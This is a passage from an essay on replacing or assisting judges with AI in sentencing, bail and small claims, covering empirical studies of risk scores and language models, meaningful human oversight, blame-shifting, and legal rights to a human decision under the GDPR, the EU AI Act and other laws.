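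That doesn't follow. Suppose three judges give the burglar 12, 18 and 24 months, and a machine always gives 20. The machine is two months from the judges' average of 18, while the judges are four months from it on average. If the right sentence is 18 months, the machine does better. But if judges as a group are too harsh and the right sentence is 12, the machine is wrong by eight months every time, and the judges are wrong by only six on average. Any system that stays near the judges' average will score well on this measure, even if that average is too harsh or too lenient.

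Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested how decision-makers balance legal rules against what seems fair in the circumstances. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with ordinary people and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments that produced about 50,000 decisions. The people tried to balance law and justice. The models largely followed whichever one their instructions mentioned and gave the other little or no weight. Showing the models precedents or asking them for reasons made little difference. Asking them to consider sympathy for a litigant, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them somewhat less rigid.

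If a sentencing system worked like this, the burglar's sentence would depend heavily on a line in the ministry's instructions. The system might give no weight to his disabled mother, who depends on him, if it were told to apply the guidelines, and it might ignore the guidelines if it were told to be fair. Developers have since replaced the models that Katz and Zamir tested, so their results may not hold for newer ones. But in Posner's experiment on the choice between states' laws, models newer than GPT-4o were no less rigid.

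In all these studies, the models decided invented cases on paper. None of them had to judge whether a witness was lying or whether a burglar's apology was sincere. The results support the claim that machines can be more consistent than judges and better at applying clear rules, but they are very little evidence that machines would sentence people more justly.

### How people rate human and machine judges

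Some researchers have instead asked how fair people find the process. In two experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) found that ordinary people considered proceedings before a human judge fairer than the same proceedings before a machine. This "human-AI fairness gap", as they call it, shrank when the machine proceedings included a hearing and when the machine's decisions were easier to understand. They report that in some circumstances people considered the machine proceedings no less fair than the human ones.

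They also looked into why people preferred the human judge, and found that the preference had more to do with expecting her decision to be accurate and thorough than with distinctively human qualities. This counts against the objection to machine judges, because it suggests that many people want a human judge because they expect better results. These people might change their minds if machines proved more accurate.

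A hearing can narrow the gap between a machine and a judge without closing it. Even if people rate a machine that holds a hearing as highly as a judge who doesn't, they may still prefer a judge who does. The comparison with a judge who holds a hearing is the one that matters to the burglar in version (a), where a judge decides without help, because he gets both a hearing and a human being.

The marketing researcher Gizem Yalcin and colleagues found a similar preference in *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (2023), in two experiments with 1,822 participants. People accepted that algorithmic judges would be cheaper and faster, but they trusted human judges more and were more willing to take a case to them. They trusted the algorithm even less when a case was emotionally complicated.

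For *A cold, technical decision-maker*, Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues (2020) held three-hour workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States. They discussed invented proposals to use algorithms in stroke diagnosis, hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. The participants thought AI was good at mechanical tasks but largely incapable of subjective or morally complex judgements. They also wanted what Woodruff and colleagues call "negotiability", the ability to go beyond the formal criteria when a case calls for it. The rigidity that Katz and Zamir later measured suggests that they had a point. But it also means that their preference was partly about results, since a flexible decision-maker may decide better in an unusual case.

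Preferences like these are some evidence that the process matters in itself. If many people feel that a machine would treat them less fairly, anyone who thinks they would lose nothing should be able to explain why they are mistaken. But there are plausible explanations. People may expect the machine to make more errors, even after being told that it doesn't. They may also be used to human judges, or hope that a judge will take pity on them.

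Tasioulas in particular can't rely heavily on surveys. He criticises the idea that ethics is about satisfying preferences, because preferences may come from prejudice, false information or getting used to bad circumstances. A defendant might prefer a judge of his own race, but that wouldn't show that such a judge gives him anything of value. By the same reasoning, if a generation that grew up with machine judges were content with them, that wouldn't prove that nothing had been lost.

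People who care only about results still have a reason to take the surveys seriously. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people obey the law partly because they see its procedures as fair. If burglars sentenced by a machine respected the court less and therefore committed more crimes, machine sentencing would lead to worse results, even if the burglars' attitude was unreasonable.

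### Diagnosis, bail, sentencing and small claims

Tasioulas expects that governments will have to weigh the gains and losses separately for each use of AI, and he doubts the answer will always be the same. Three features of a decision seem to matter most.

| Decision | Can anyone check the answer later? | Does it pass judgement on the person? | What does delay cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer diagnosis | Usually | No | The disease may spread |
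| Bail | Partly, if the defendant is released | Slightly | People stay in jail who could be at home |
| Criminal sentence | No | Yes | Uncertainty, and sometimes extra time in custody |
| Small claim | Often, if it depends on documents | Rarely | People give up money they are owed |

The case for using a machine is strongest where people can check its answers and where it doesn't pass judgement on anyone, as in cancer diagnosis. Ordinary people seem to draw a similar distinction. Woodruff and colleagues mention earlier British research in which members of the public put accuracy ahead of explanation in healthcare, but not in the other situations they considered. That research was about explanations, not human decision-makers, so it supports the contrast between medicine and sentencing only indirectly.

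Small claims vary more than the table suggests. If the tenant's landlord forgot to return her deposit, she probably wants the money and doesn't care who orders him to pay. If he says she broke a window and lied about it, she has more reason to want a person to hear her, even though the sum is the same.

The outcome view should also count effects on the whole legal system. Tasioulas worries that if machines take over most decisions, people will lose the skill of judging and find it harder to notice when the machines go wrong. Automating small claims would be risky in this way if junior judges learned their trade there. A government could keep some cases for human judges to practise on, although those litigants might object to waiting longer so that a judge could learn.

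### Consent and the AI arbitrator

A person who knows what they would lose and gain by having a machine decide might choose the machine. Posner thinks that AI may become established in private arbitration before it does in the courts, because it promises much faster and cheaper decisions. Bridget McCormack of the American Arbitration Association, whose AI Arbitrator drafts awards in construction disputes, was previously chief justice of Michigan. Feiner reports in *All rise for JudgeGPT* that her job there included reviewing complaints that lower judges had overlooked key evidence. A machine would also make mistakes, but it would have time to read all of its cases.

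Two building firms that disagree about an invoice are good candidates for such a system. Both can afford advice and are free to refuse. They may reasonably prefer a quick answer to the attention of an experienced arbitrator, and if a human judge is valuable only for the parties' sake, nobody else has grounds to complain. A human arbitrator still reviews the draft and issues the award, so their consent is more relevant to version (b), where a judge passes a sentence that a machine has recommended, than to version (c), where the machine decides.

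Consent means less when one side wrote the contract. If a phone company's terms send every complaint to a machine, most customers will have agreed without reading them. A customer who did read them might find that every other company had the same terms.

The burglar's consent would matter if he had a real choice. If he could see a judge on Thursday or accept the machine's sentence on Tuesday, and he chose Tuesday, he could hardly complain later that he hadn't faced a human judge. But if he had to wait in a cell for a year to see the judge, he might choose the machine out of desperation. And if a sentence is partly the community's condemnation of a crime, the family he robbed and the wider public also have an interest in who delivers it, and he can't waive that interest for them.

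### What would justify the change for the burglar

Suppose a ministry is considering a move from version (a) to version (c), which includes a right of appeal to a human judge. No single sentence in the range is correct, so any gain in accuracy has to come from fewer factual mistakes, such as counting another man's conviction against the defendant.

If judges made a mistake of this sort in 1 case in 20, adding four months to the sentence, and the machine made it in only 1 case in 100, then using the machine would cut the number of burglars who serve four months too long from 250 to 50 in every 5,000. But before anyone knows which cases contain the mistake, each burglar's expected gain is only about five days (4 per cent of four months). Some burglars would reasonably give up those five days to have a judge hear them and explain the sentence, and others would not.

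Judges' mistakes fall unevenly, which the average doesn't show. The 200 men the machine would have spared each serve four extra months so that everyone can have a human judge, and none of them agreed to that. If replacing the judge were the only way to spare them, their extra months would be a strong argument for the machine. But the ministry could instead have the machine check every file for convictions that belong to someone else, show the judge any doubtful ones, and leave the sentence to her. If she paid attention to the warnings, most of the 200 would be spared and everyone would still have a human judge. So for accuracy to justify version (c), the machine has to be more accurate than a judge who has its help, not just more accurate than a judge working alone.

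The machine could give the same sentence in every identical case, so the ministry could cite fairness between burglars as another reason for the change. Narrower ranges would achieve part of that fairness and still leave a judge to choose within them. Posner said in his lecture that he wants a person to make such choices in close cases, "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". People could argue about a machine's choice too, but a judge can take part in the argument and may see the next case differently because of it.

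Delay is harder to deal with, because a judge has only so many hours. If the burglar waits in custody and the court counts that time towards his sentence, waiting eight months for an 18-month sentence won't lengthen his time in prison. But if he waits 20 months, he will have served two months too many before anybody sentences him, or eight too many if he should have got 12. No explanation from a judge is worth eight extra months in a cell, so a country with delays that long should at least offer him sentencing by the machine.

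But sentencing someone who has admitted everything doesn't take long, perhaps half an hour in court and some time with the file. If judges are so busy that he has to wait 20 months, the ministry could have the machine decide their unpaid-invoice cases instead. The people in those cases would probably miss a human judge less than he would, and the judges would have more time to sentence burglars.

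## Human oversight and meaningful human control

A ministry that keeps judges for burglary cases may still want a machine to save them time. As a compromise, the machine could propose each sentence and a judge could approve it, as in version (b). Many people recommend something like this. John, Aiswarya and Panachakel (2025) argue in *Ethical Challenges of Using Artificial Intelligence in Judiciary* that final authority and responsibility should stay with human judges. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI. The proximate-decision-maker objection would no longer apply if a person really settled every case, but a person can be in the loop without settling any of them.

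### Approval, override, sampling and appeal

A court could require a judge to approve each of the machine's sentences before it takes effect, or it could let the sentences take effect automatically and give a supervisor the power to override them. Both arrangements give a human the final say, but they differ when nobody acts. Under the first arrangement, a convicted burglar waits until a judge acts, whereas under the second he goes to prison for as long as the machine decided. A busy supervisor will probably leave most sentences unchanged.

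Judges could also check a random sample. Suppose again that 50 of the machine's 5,000 sentences a year are seriously wrong. If judges read 1 file in 20, they will read 250 a year and can expect to find two or three of the bad sentences. That might alert the ministry to a fault in the system, but it won't help most of the people whose sentences are wrong. Under version (c), judges review a sentence only if the burglar appeals.

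Tasioulas suggests that human supervision and override could temper the loss when robots pass sentence. He doubts that this can work everywhere, because supervising every decision an autonomous weapon makes on a battlefield could remove the advantages of having one. Courts have more time for such supervision. Of these arrangements, only approval has a person consider every case before the sentence begins, so it is the most promising answer to the objection.

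### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the political debate about autonomous weapons. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it, based on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people control their own actions. On that theory, the process that leads someone to act must respond to reasons and must be the person's own. A man whose agoraphobia stops him from going outside to help an injured stranger fails the first requirement, because he sees a good reason to go but can't act on it. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons but fails the second, because somebody else put the process there.

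Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply these ideas to a whole arrangement of people and machines:

- Tracking: the system's behaviour responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, so that if the reasons were different, its behaviour would be too.
- Tracing: at least one person who helps to design or use the system understands what it can do and how it may affect people, and also understands that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. (Being in a position to understand these things is enough.)

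We can apply the tracking condition to version (b) by changing a fact about the burglar and asking whether his sentence would change. He looks after his disabled mother, which a judge might consider a reason for a shorter sentence. If the software doesn't account for this but the judge does and takes two months off, the judge and the software together still track that reason. If the judge signs whatever sentence appears on the screen, version (b) tracks only the reasons that the software tracks.

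The tracing condition is hard to meet. The judge knows that people will hold her responsible for the sentence, because her name is on it. But she may not know that the software recommends longer sentences for people who speak through interpreters. The engineers may know this and assume that judges will correct for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same problem in the army, where programmers might understand a weapon's limits but think commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In each case, nobody understands both the system and their own responsibility for its use, so the condition fails.

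They think users should therefore check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, as a pilot checks an aircraft before a flight, and that designers must make such checks reasonably easy. Before her first case, the judge should ask how the software handles interpreted hearings. If the company treats the answer as a trade secret, she has good reason not to use the software.

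These conditions are weaker than the objection's. The reasons that a system tracks can be those of its designers or of the legislature, and the person to whom we trace its behaviour can be far removed from the case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that control doesn't require being the proximate cause of the result. A ministry that understood its system thoroughly and accepted responsibility for it could have meaningful human control over version (c), where the machine passes sentence and no judge opens the file. The minister could not then plead surprise if sentences went wrong, which would help to close a gap in culpability, but nobody would have decided that this burglar should get 18 months.

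Meaningful human control doesn't guarantee good aims either. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may meet both conditions, and so may a justice minister who wants harsh sentences and gets them.

### Judges with risk scores in Virginia

Reformers hoped that risk scores would standardise decisions and reserve prison for the most dangerous offenders. In a briefing on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) warned that the effects depend crucially on how judges use the scores. Their *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019) examines Virginia more closely. In the early 2000s the state's courts began using one score to divert low-risk, nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and another to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. Judges kept the final say over every sentence.

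Stevenson and Doleac tested whether judges paid attention to the system's recommendations by comparing offenders whose scores fell just on either side of a cutoff. These offenders were nearly identical, but the system recommended diversion only for those on one side. Nonviolent offenders who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed out, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. The recommendations therefore influenced judges, but judges still diverted fewer than half of the people for whom the system recommended it.

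Stevenson and Doleac also compared offenders eligible for a risk score with ineligible offenders, before and after the reform. Overall, nonviolent offenders spent as much time in custody as before, because longer sentences for people with high scores offset shorter ones for people with low scores. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

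One reason is that judges were often lenient with young offenders, who tend to have high scores because youth predicts reoffending. Courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less culpable. The reform raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the rise would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

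The judges' departures from the scores lend some support to the objection, although anyone who wanted the scores to reduce crime will see them as a failure of compliance. The judges were weighing something that the score left out, and they could have explained it to the young man in front of them. The score and the judges' discretion together tracked more of the relevant reasons than the score alone.

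The reform had no clear effect on racial disparities across the state, but disparities grew in the courts where the score seemed to influence judges most. This was partly because black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges using their discretion were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with black defendants who had the same scores. Each judge might have had a respectable explanation for each sentence, and a reviewer who read the files one at a time could easily have missed the pattern.

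### A randomised trial in Utah

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a newer trial, which studied bail decisions in four Utah counties. The judges used the Public Safety Assessment, which rates the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. The ratings are based on the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history, and local rules turn them into a recommendation. The researchers randomly chose the defendants for whom judges would see the recommendation. They also worked out the recommendation for the other defendants, so they could tell how often judges' decisions matched recommendations they hadn't seen.

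The table covers 9,855 cases and gives each result as a share of all cases in its column. "Release" means release without cash bail.

| Recommendation and decision | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Release recommended, judge released | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Release recommended, judge did not release | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Release not recommended, judge released | 5.0% | 5.6% |
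| Release not recommended, judge did not release | 29.0% | 30.3% |

Judges who saw the recommendation departed from it in 51.7 per cent of cases, nearly always to be harsher. When they did not see it, they disagreed with it in 57.7 per cent. Showing it to them therefore removed only about a tenth of the disagreements, so they were not simply rubber-stamping it.

It is harder to say whether the advice improved their decisions. In the study's combined figures, about 16 per cent of defendants were rearrested within two years when the judge had not seen the recommendation, and about 17 per cent when the judge had. Chance could easily explain that difference. Judges who saw the recommendation also released more people (23.6 per cent rather than 18.3), so the advice may have spared some defendants bail without a noticeable increase in crime. But Imai and colleagues caution that raw rearrest rates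 can't show how often judges were right, because nobody knows what each defendant would have done after the opposite decision.

They make a similar criticism of risk scores themselves. A score estimates what a defendant will do if the judge doesn't intervene, but not whether bail would change that. Bail might stop one high-risk defendant from reoffending, make no difference to another, and make a low-risk defendant more likely to offend, perhaps because he loses his job while looking for the money. A judge who reads "high risk" as "set bail" has misunderstood what the software calculated, and so lacks part of the understanding that tracing requires.

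The trial also shows that a person can decide a case without the kind of exchange that Tasioulas values in a court trial. The Utah judges worked through an online system, using the charges, a police officer's short sworn statement and whatever criminal records they chose to look up. There was no hearing, and neither the defendant nor a lawyer could say anything.

### What overseers can't do

The usual fear about version (b) is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice more than it deserves and to stop looking for mistakes. Judges in Virginia and Utah mostly had the opposite habit. They were experienced, had aims of their own, and saw only a simple score about one aspect of the case. A language model can give a judge a finished draft that discusses the burglar's record, his remorse and his mother and concludes that he should get 18 months, which is more tempting to accept than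 a score. She can disagree with a score just by thinking that something else matters more, but to disagree with the draft she may have to find what is wrong with a page of sensible reasoning or write a page of her own. The trials of risk scores therefore provide little reassurance about drafts.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require officials to keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green objects that all these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, when the evidence suggests otherwise. People defer to bad advice, and when they override a machine they often make the result worse. The court in the Loomis case made the same assumption when it trusted judges not to let a risk score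 determine a sentence.

Green also thinks that these policies give false reassurance. A ministry that couldn't defend a sentencing system on its merits may get it approved by promising that a judge will check every sentence. He would require the agency to show that its form of oversight works and to win public approval before using the system. A ministry could gather some of this evidence by adding test files to judges' lists, each with a recommendation that wrongly relied on another person's conviction. If judges noticed 30 of 100 such mistakes, the public would have some idea of how reliable their checks were.

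This is a strong argument against relying on reviewers for accuracy, but it bears less directly on answerability. A judge who works alone also misses mistakes in the file, yet she can still answer for the sentence she chooses. The greater danger to answerability is that she may defer without realising it. If she sees 18 months on the screen before she has thought about the case, it may come to seem the natural figure, and she will sincerely tell the burglar that it was her own view.

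### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the nearest human operator who takes the blame when a complex system fails, even if they had little control over it. The operator protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as the front of a car protects the people inside by crumpling in a crash.

Green also finds that blame shifts to frontline staff, and discusses a case in Detroit where police arrested the wrong man after a mistaken facial recognition match. The officers were partly to blame, because they should have treated the match as only the start of their investigation. The human in the crumple zone has usually done something wrong, which makes it easy to stop asking who chose the system and decided how people would use it.

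Suppose a judge has four hours to approve 40 sentencing recommendations, or six minutes for each. A newspaper discovers that one burglar got four extra months because of another man's conviction. The ministry correctly points out that a judge approved the sentence. How much blame she deserves depends on whether she could have found the mistake in six minutes with the documents she had, and whether she could have refused to hear 40 cases. If she could have done neither, most of the blame belongs to whoever drew up her list.

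Blame can also shift from the human to the machine. Virginia's risk score for sex offenders could only raise the recommended maximum sentence, but after its introduction their sentences became shorter overall. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have reoffended. A low score may have protected them from criticism, so they felt able to be lenient. If this hypothesis is right, the machine acted as a crumple zone for the judges. A burglar might benefit from that protection, but would have less reason to welcome it if a judge used a score to justify a harsh sentence.

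### Explanations and misplaced blame

Better explanations may help, because a judge who knows why the machine recommended 18 months can assess the reasons. But Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, worry that explanations a system produces after its decision may lead people to blame the wrong party. Their worry does not extend to systems simple enough for people to follow throughout.

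People blame one another partly for acting on bad reasons, so if a machine appears to give its reasons, they may start to blame the machine and forget about its developers. Lima and colleagues mention research in which people blamed machines that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. That research did not depend on the machines giving explanations, so the claim that explanations shift more blame from developers to machines is plausible but not yet established.

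Explanations may also shift blame to the person affected. Many systems explain a result by describing a small change that would have altered it. The burglar might learn that he would have got 15 months if he had expressed remorse more fully. This suggests that he had control over his sentence and is to blame for its length, even if he said little only because he was speaking through an interpreter. Lima and colleagues point out that such explanations often give people no real control. They also fear that companies could exploit these explanations, since whoever designs them decides what they include. A company could mention the burglar's short apology and leave out the transcripts from which its system learned to penalise short apologies.

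The judge is at risk too, because users are closest to the harm and may take blame that belongs to the developers. If the software gave her an explanation, people will expect her to have spotted what was wrong with it. Lima and colleagues recommend asking, before building a system, whether it needs explanations, and preferring models that people can understand directly. They also want developers to test explanations on the people who will receive them, and argue for binding regulation because they don't expect developers to take enough responsibility voluntarily. This suggests that the burglar should learn who chose the system and who can change it, as well as getting an explanation.

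### Making oversight work

Defenders of human oversight can reply that most of these failures come from bad working conditions. The Ford School's *In the Media* (2025) quotes Green himself telling the Financial Times that human overseers have many cases and tight schedules. If the judge had half an hour for each burglar instead of six minutes, she could read the file and think about it. But she would get through only 8 cases in a morning, and the court would need five judges to hear all 40. The machine was attractive because it saved time, and it would then save very little. It could still shorten her preparation, for instance by checking whose convictions are in the file.

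The court could also delay the machine's advice. The judge would read the file and enter a provisional sentence with a few reasons before seeing the recommendation. Green discusses early decisions of this kind, and written reasons, as possible improvements. If the judge had entered 16 months and the machine recommended 18, she could keep her figure or change it, and the court would have a record of her choice. That record would be much better evidence of whether the recommendation affected the sentence than a judge's assurance, at a later hearing, that a score had made no difference.

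A judge who knows that a recommendation is coming might enter a careless guess. The court could detect this by looking at many cases. If her provisional sentence differs from the machine's in 60 per cent of cases but her final sentence differs in only 2 per cent, she has given way in nearly all the disagreements. She might have had a good reason each time, but it is more likely that the machine is deciding.

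Written reasons help most when the court requires them for every sentence it imposes. If a judge has to write them only when she departs from the recommendation, agreeing with it is easier. Language models make written reasons less reliable as evidence of the judge's own thinking, because a model can take only seconds to draft a convincing justification for a term of 14, 18 or 22 months. A few rough notes that she made before seeing the draft may be better evidence than the polished judgment.

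She also needs real authority to depart from the recommendation. The law may give her complete discretion, but she will hesitate to use it if the ministry publishes a list of the judges who depart most often, or if releasing a burglar early might end her career. Her sentences still need some scrutiny, given what happened to black defendants in Virginia's most responsive courts. Other judges could examine patterns in her sentences, including those where she agreed with the machine, without requiring her to agree with it in any particular case.

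### Deciding a sentence and signing it

A judge who accepts the sentence a machine recommends for a burglar can still answer for it, provided she also thinks it is the right sentence. A simple test is whether her explanation still holds without the recommendation. It does if she tells him that he planned the burglary, that he has done this before, and that she would have given him longer if not for his mother, because she could have given all of those reasons without the software.

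If a judge can only say that she saw no reason to depart from the system's recommended sentence, she has checked the sentence but not chosen it. Her check may spare the defendant a serious mistake, and when the system is good and many cases are waiting, it may be all the court has time for.

In that case the court should describe the judge's role accurately. A notice saying that a machine chose the sentence and she checked it for errors would disappoint some burglars, but they would know where to complain. If the notice had only her signature, a burglar would ask her for reasons she doesn't have, and the people who chose the system and gave her six minutes to review its work would hear nothing from him.

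## Legal rights to a human decision, to reasons and to appeal

The burglar's legal rights determine whether he can insist on a judge who really decides, or even on an honest notice of who did. The three main protections in laws on automated decisions are a right to have a human make the decision, a right to an explanation of it, and a right to challenge it before somebody who can change it.

Each right addresses a different part of the objection. Only a right to a human decision can provide the decision-maker described in premises 2 and 3, who shares in human solidarity with the burglar and can answer for this particular sentence. A right to reasons covers explanation, which is one part of answerability, but an engineer who has never had a view about the burglary could supply an accurate explanation. A right to challenge bears on premise 5 because it lets an individual call someone to account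 for a single result. But if the reviewer only checks that the system worked properly, there is still nobody who has decided that the burglar should get 18 months.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best-known right to a human decision is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble's examples are recruitment without any human intervention and the automatic refusal of an online credit application, so the article covers job seekers like Harry.

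The exceptions allow an organisation to automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The person is then entitled to human involvement only after the automated decision has been made.

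A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve", since the decision would then not be "solely" automated. The *SCHUFA* ruling makes this harder, because a credit score itself counts as the decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

Article 22 doesn't protect the burglar, because the GDPR leaves criminal justice to a separate EU directive. The directive prohibits purely automated decisions that seriously affect people unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. A country could therefore argue that a statute introducing version (c), with its appeal to a human judge, complies with the directive. The burglar might do better to rely on his right to a fair trial.

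In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. The contract exception would apply even if a person could have made the decision instead. The campaign network EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a draft by the member states' governments that appeared to drop the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. A summary by the Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, doesn't include Article 22 among the main GDPR changes in that position. Talks with the European Parliament will start once its members have agreed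 their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. For now, the existing text of Article 22 still applies.

In *SCHUFA*, the EU court read Article 22 as a prohibition, so an employer needs a justification before it lets software reject Harry. If he had only a right to opt out, he would first have to discover that software was reading his applications.

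### The right to an explanation

The leading case on explanations began when a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to an Austrian customer, identified as CK. The company relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, which had rated her creditworthiness too low. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", but the information it provided suggested that she was creditworthy. In October 2019 an Austrian court found this explanation insufficient. The authority responsible for enforcing that decision then refused to act, saying the agency had done enough, although the agency had told CK nothing more.

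In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the EU settled what the GDPR entitles someone in CK's position to know. The agency has to explain, in a form she can understand, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation is enough. It may be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

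The agency can't refuse just by citing trade secrets. It must show the protected material to a regulator or court, which weighs the agency's interests against hers. The Court of Justice of the EU also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. Eric Loomis would have benefited from a similar procedure in Wisconsin, where nobody had to show a judge how COMPAS weighted the facts about him.

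The ruling addresses several worries about machine explanations. It limits secrecy and requires plain language. The words "actually applied" also rule out a persuasive justification that played no part in the decision. But the explanation doesn't have to justify the result, so the agency might comply by telling CK that she would have passed if she had lived at a different address.

The judges valued explanations mainly because people need them to contest decisions. This gives little support to premise 3, on which answerability matters whatever the outcome. CK's experience also shows that enforcing a legal right can take more persistence than most people would have over a cheap phone contract. More than five years after she won in Austria, courts were still working out what the agency owed her.

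### The AI Act, Britain and California

The GDPR's right to an explanation is clearest when a machine decides alone. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make with a machine's help, as in version (b). It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a "high-risk" system. It covers most of the act's high-risk categories, including recruitment, credit and the courts. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right doesn't apply where other EU law already provides it, and EU or national law can create further exceptions.

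Article 14 of the act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. Article 14 places this duty on developers but gives no right to the person affected. A supervisor who could override any of 5,000 sentences but never opened a case file would have these powers but would not have decided any of the sentences.

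The act classes systems as high-risk if they help judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case, but not if they only do routine administration. Its preamble states that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". A preamble isn't binding by itself, so the act regulates machine assistance in court more clearly than it forbids a machine judge.

Most of this protection has not taken effect yet. In May 2026, Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reported that EU governments had confirmed a deal to change the act's timetable. The high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to AI systems used in courts. Article 86 is in a different part of the act but depends on the same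 high-risk categories, so it may have little practical effect before those dates.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the prohibition in the British version of Article 22 with rules that generally allow significant automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. The old restrictions largely survive for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information. Like the Commission's proposal, the act changes the default from a human decision to a machine decision that a human may reconsider. The act is clearer about what counts as human involvement, because it treats a decision as automated unless a person had "meaningful" involvement in it.

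| Law | Who can use it | What triggers it | What they can get | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | People whose personal data an organisation uses, outside criminal justice | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A human decision, or human intervention afterwards | Contract, authorising law, explicit consent |
| GDPR, Article 15 | The same people | The same kind of decision | An explanation they can understand | Trade secrets and other people's data, weighed case by case |
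| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by most high-risk systems | A significant decision based on the system's output that they consider harmful | An account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Other EU law, and exceptions in EU or national law |
| UK act of 2025 | People whose personal data an organisation uses | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest | Stricter rules for sensitive data |

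California took a narrower approach in September 2026, when it banned firing decisions made by AI alone. Firing is a good candidate for such a rule because it often involves judging how someone has worked. But "alone" raises the same difficulty as "solely", since a manager could sign a list of names that software had produced. The ban also doesn't help Harry, because he hasn't been hired yet.

### Rules for courts

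Some rules address judging directly. In *From digital rights to international human rights*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany traces the right to a human decision back to a French data law of 1978. In its original form, the law barred officials and companies from assessing someone's conduct solely on the basis of an automated profile, and barred courts from basing such an assessment on a profile even partly. This comes close to Tasioulas's view that evaluating a person is different from predicting an outcome. The law would probably have kept a COMPAS score out of the reasons for Loomis's sentence, even though a human judge imposed the sentence.

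More recent rules vary in strength. In July 2025 the High Court of the Indian state of Kerala told its district judges not to use AI to reach any finding, order or judgment. China's Supreme People's Court had ruled in 2022 that AI may not decide cases in place of judges, however far the technology advances. Under the 2025 guidance for England and Wales, judges are personally responsible for whatever they issue in their names. This implies that the judge is human, but it doesn't expressly forbid a machine judge. UNESCO's 2025 guidelines for courts treat AI as an aid to judges rather than a replacement, but they are not binding.

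Guidance for judges doesn't necessarily restrict the people who design court procedures. English judges are personally responsible for their orders, yet an algorithm already sets the instalments in the Online Civil Money Claims service. A ministry could introduce version (c) without any judge breaking the guidance, because no judge would be using AI.

### A human right to a human decision

A government can repeal an ordinary statute, so some lawyers want to make the right to a human decision a human right. According to Shany, a human right differs from an ordinary digital right in that everybody has it, nobody can lose it through their status or conduct, and states must protect it, including against companies. A human right to a human decision need not be absolute, since states may restrict most human rights to protect other people's rights or important public interests.

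He argues that the right to a human decision is well on its way to this status. Besides the European laws, he cites China's 2021 law on personal information, consumer laws in some American states, an African Union convention that took effect in 2023, and digital charters in Portugal, Spain and Italy. Lawmakers have also defended the right with arguments that resemble those for established human rights. They have appealed to dignity, equality and participation, and objected to replacing human beings with their "data shadows".

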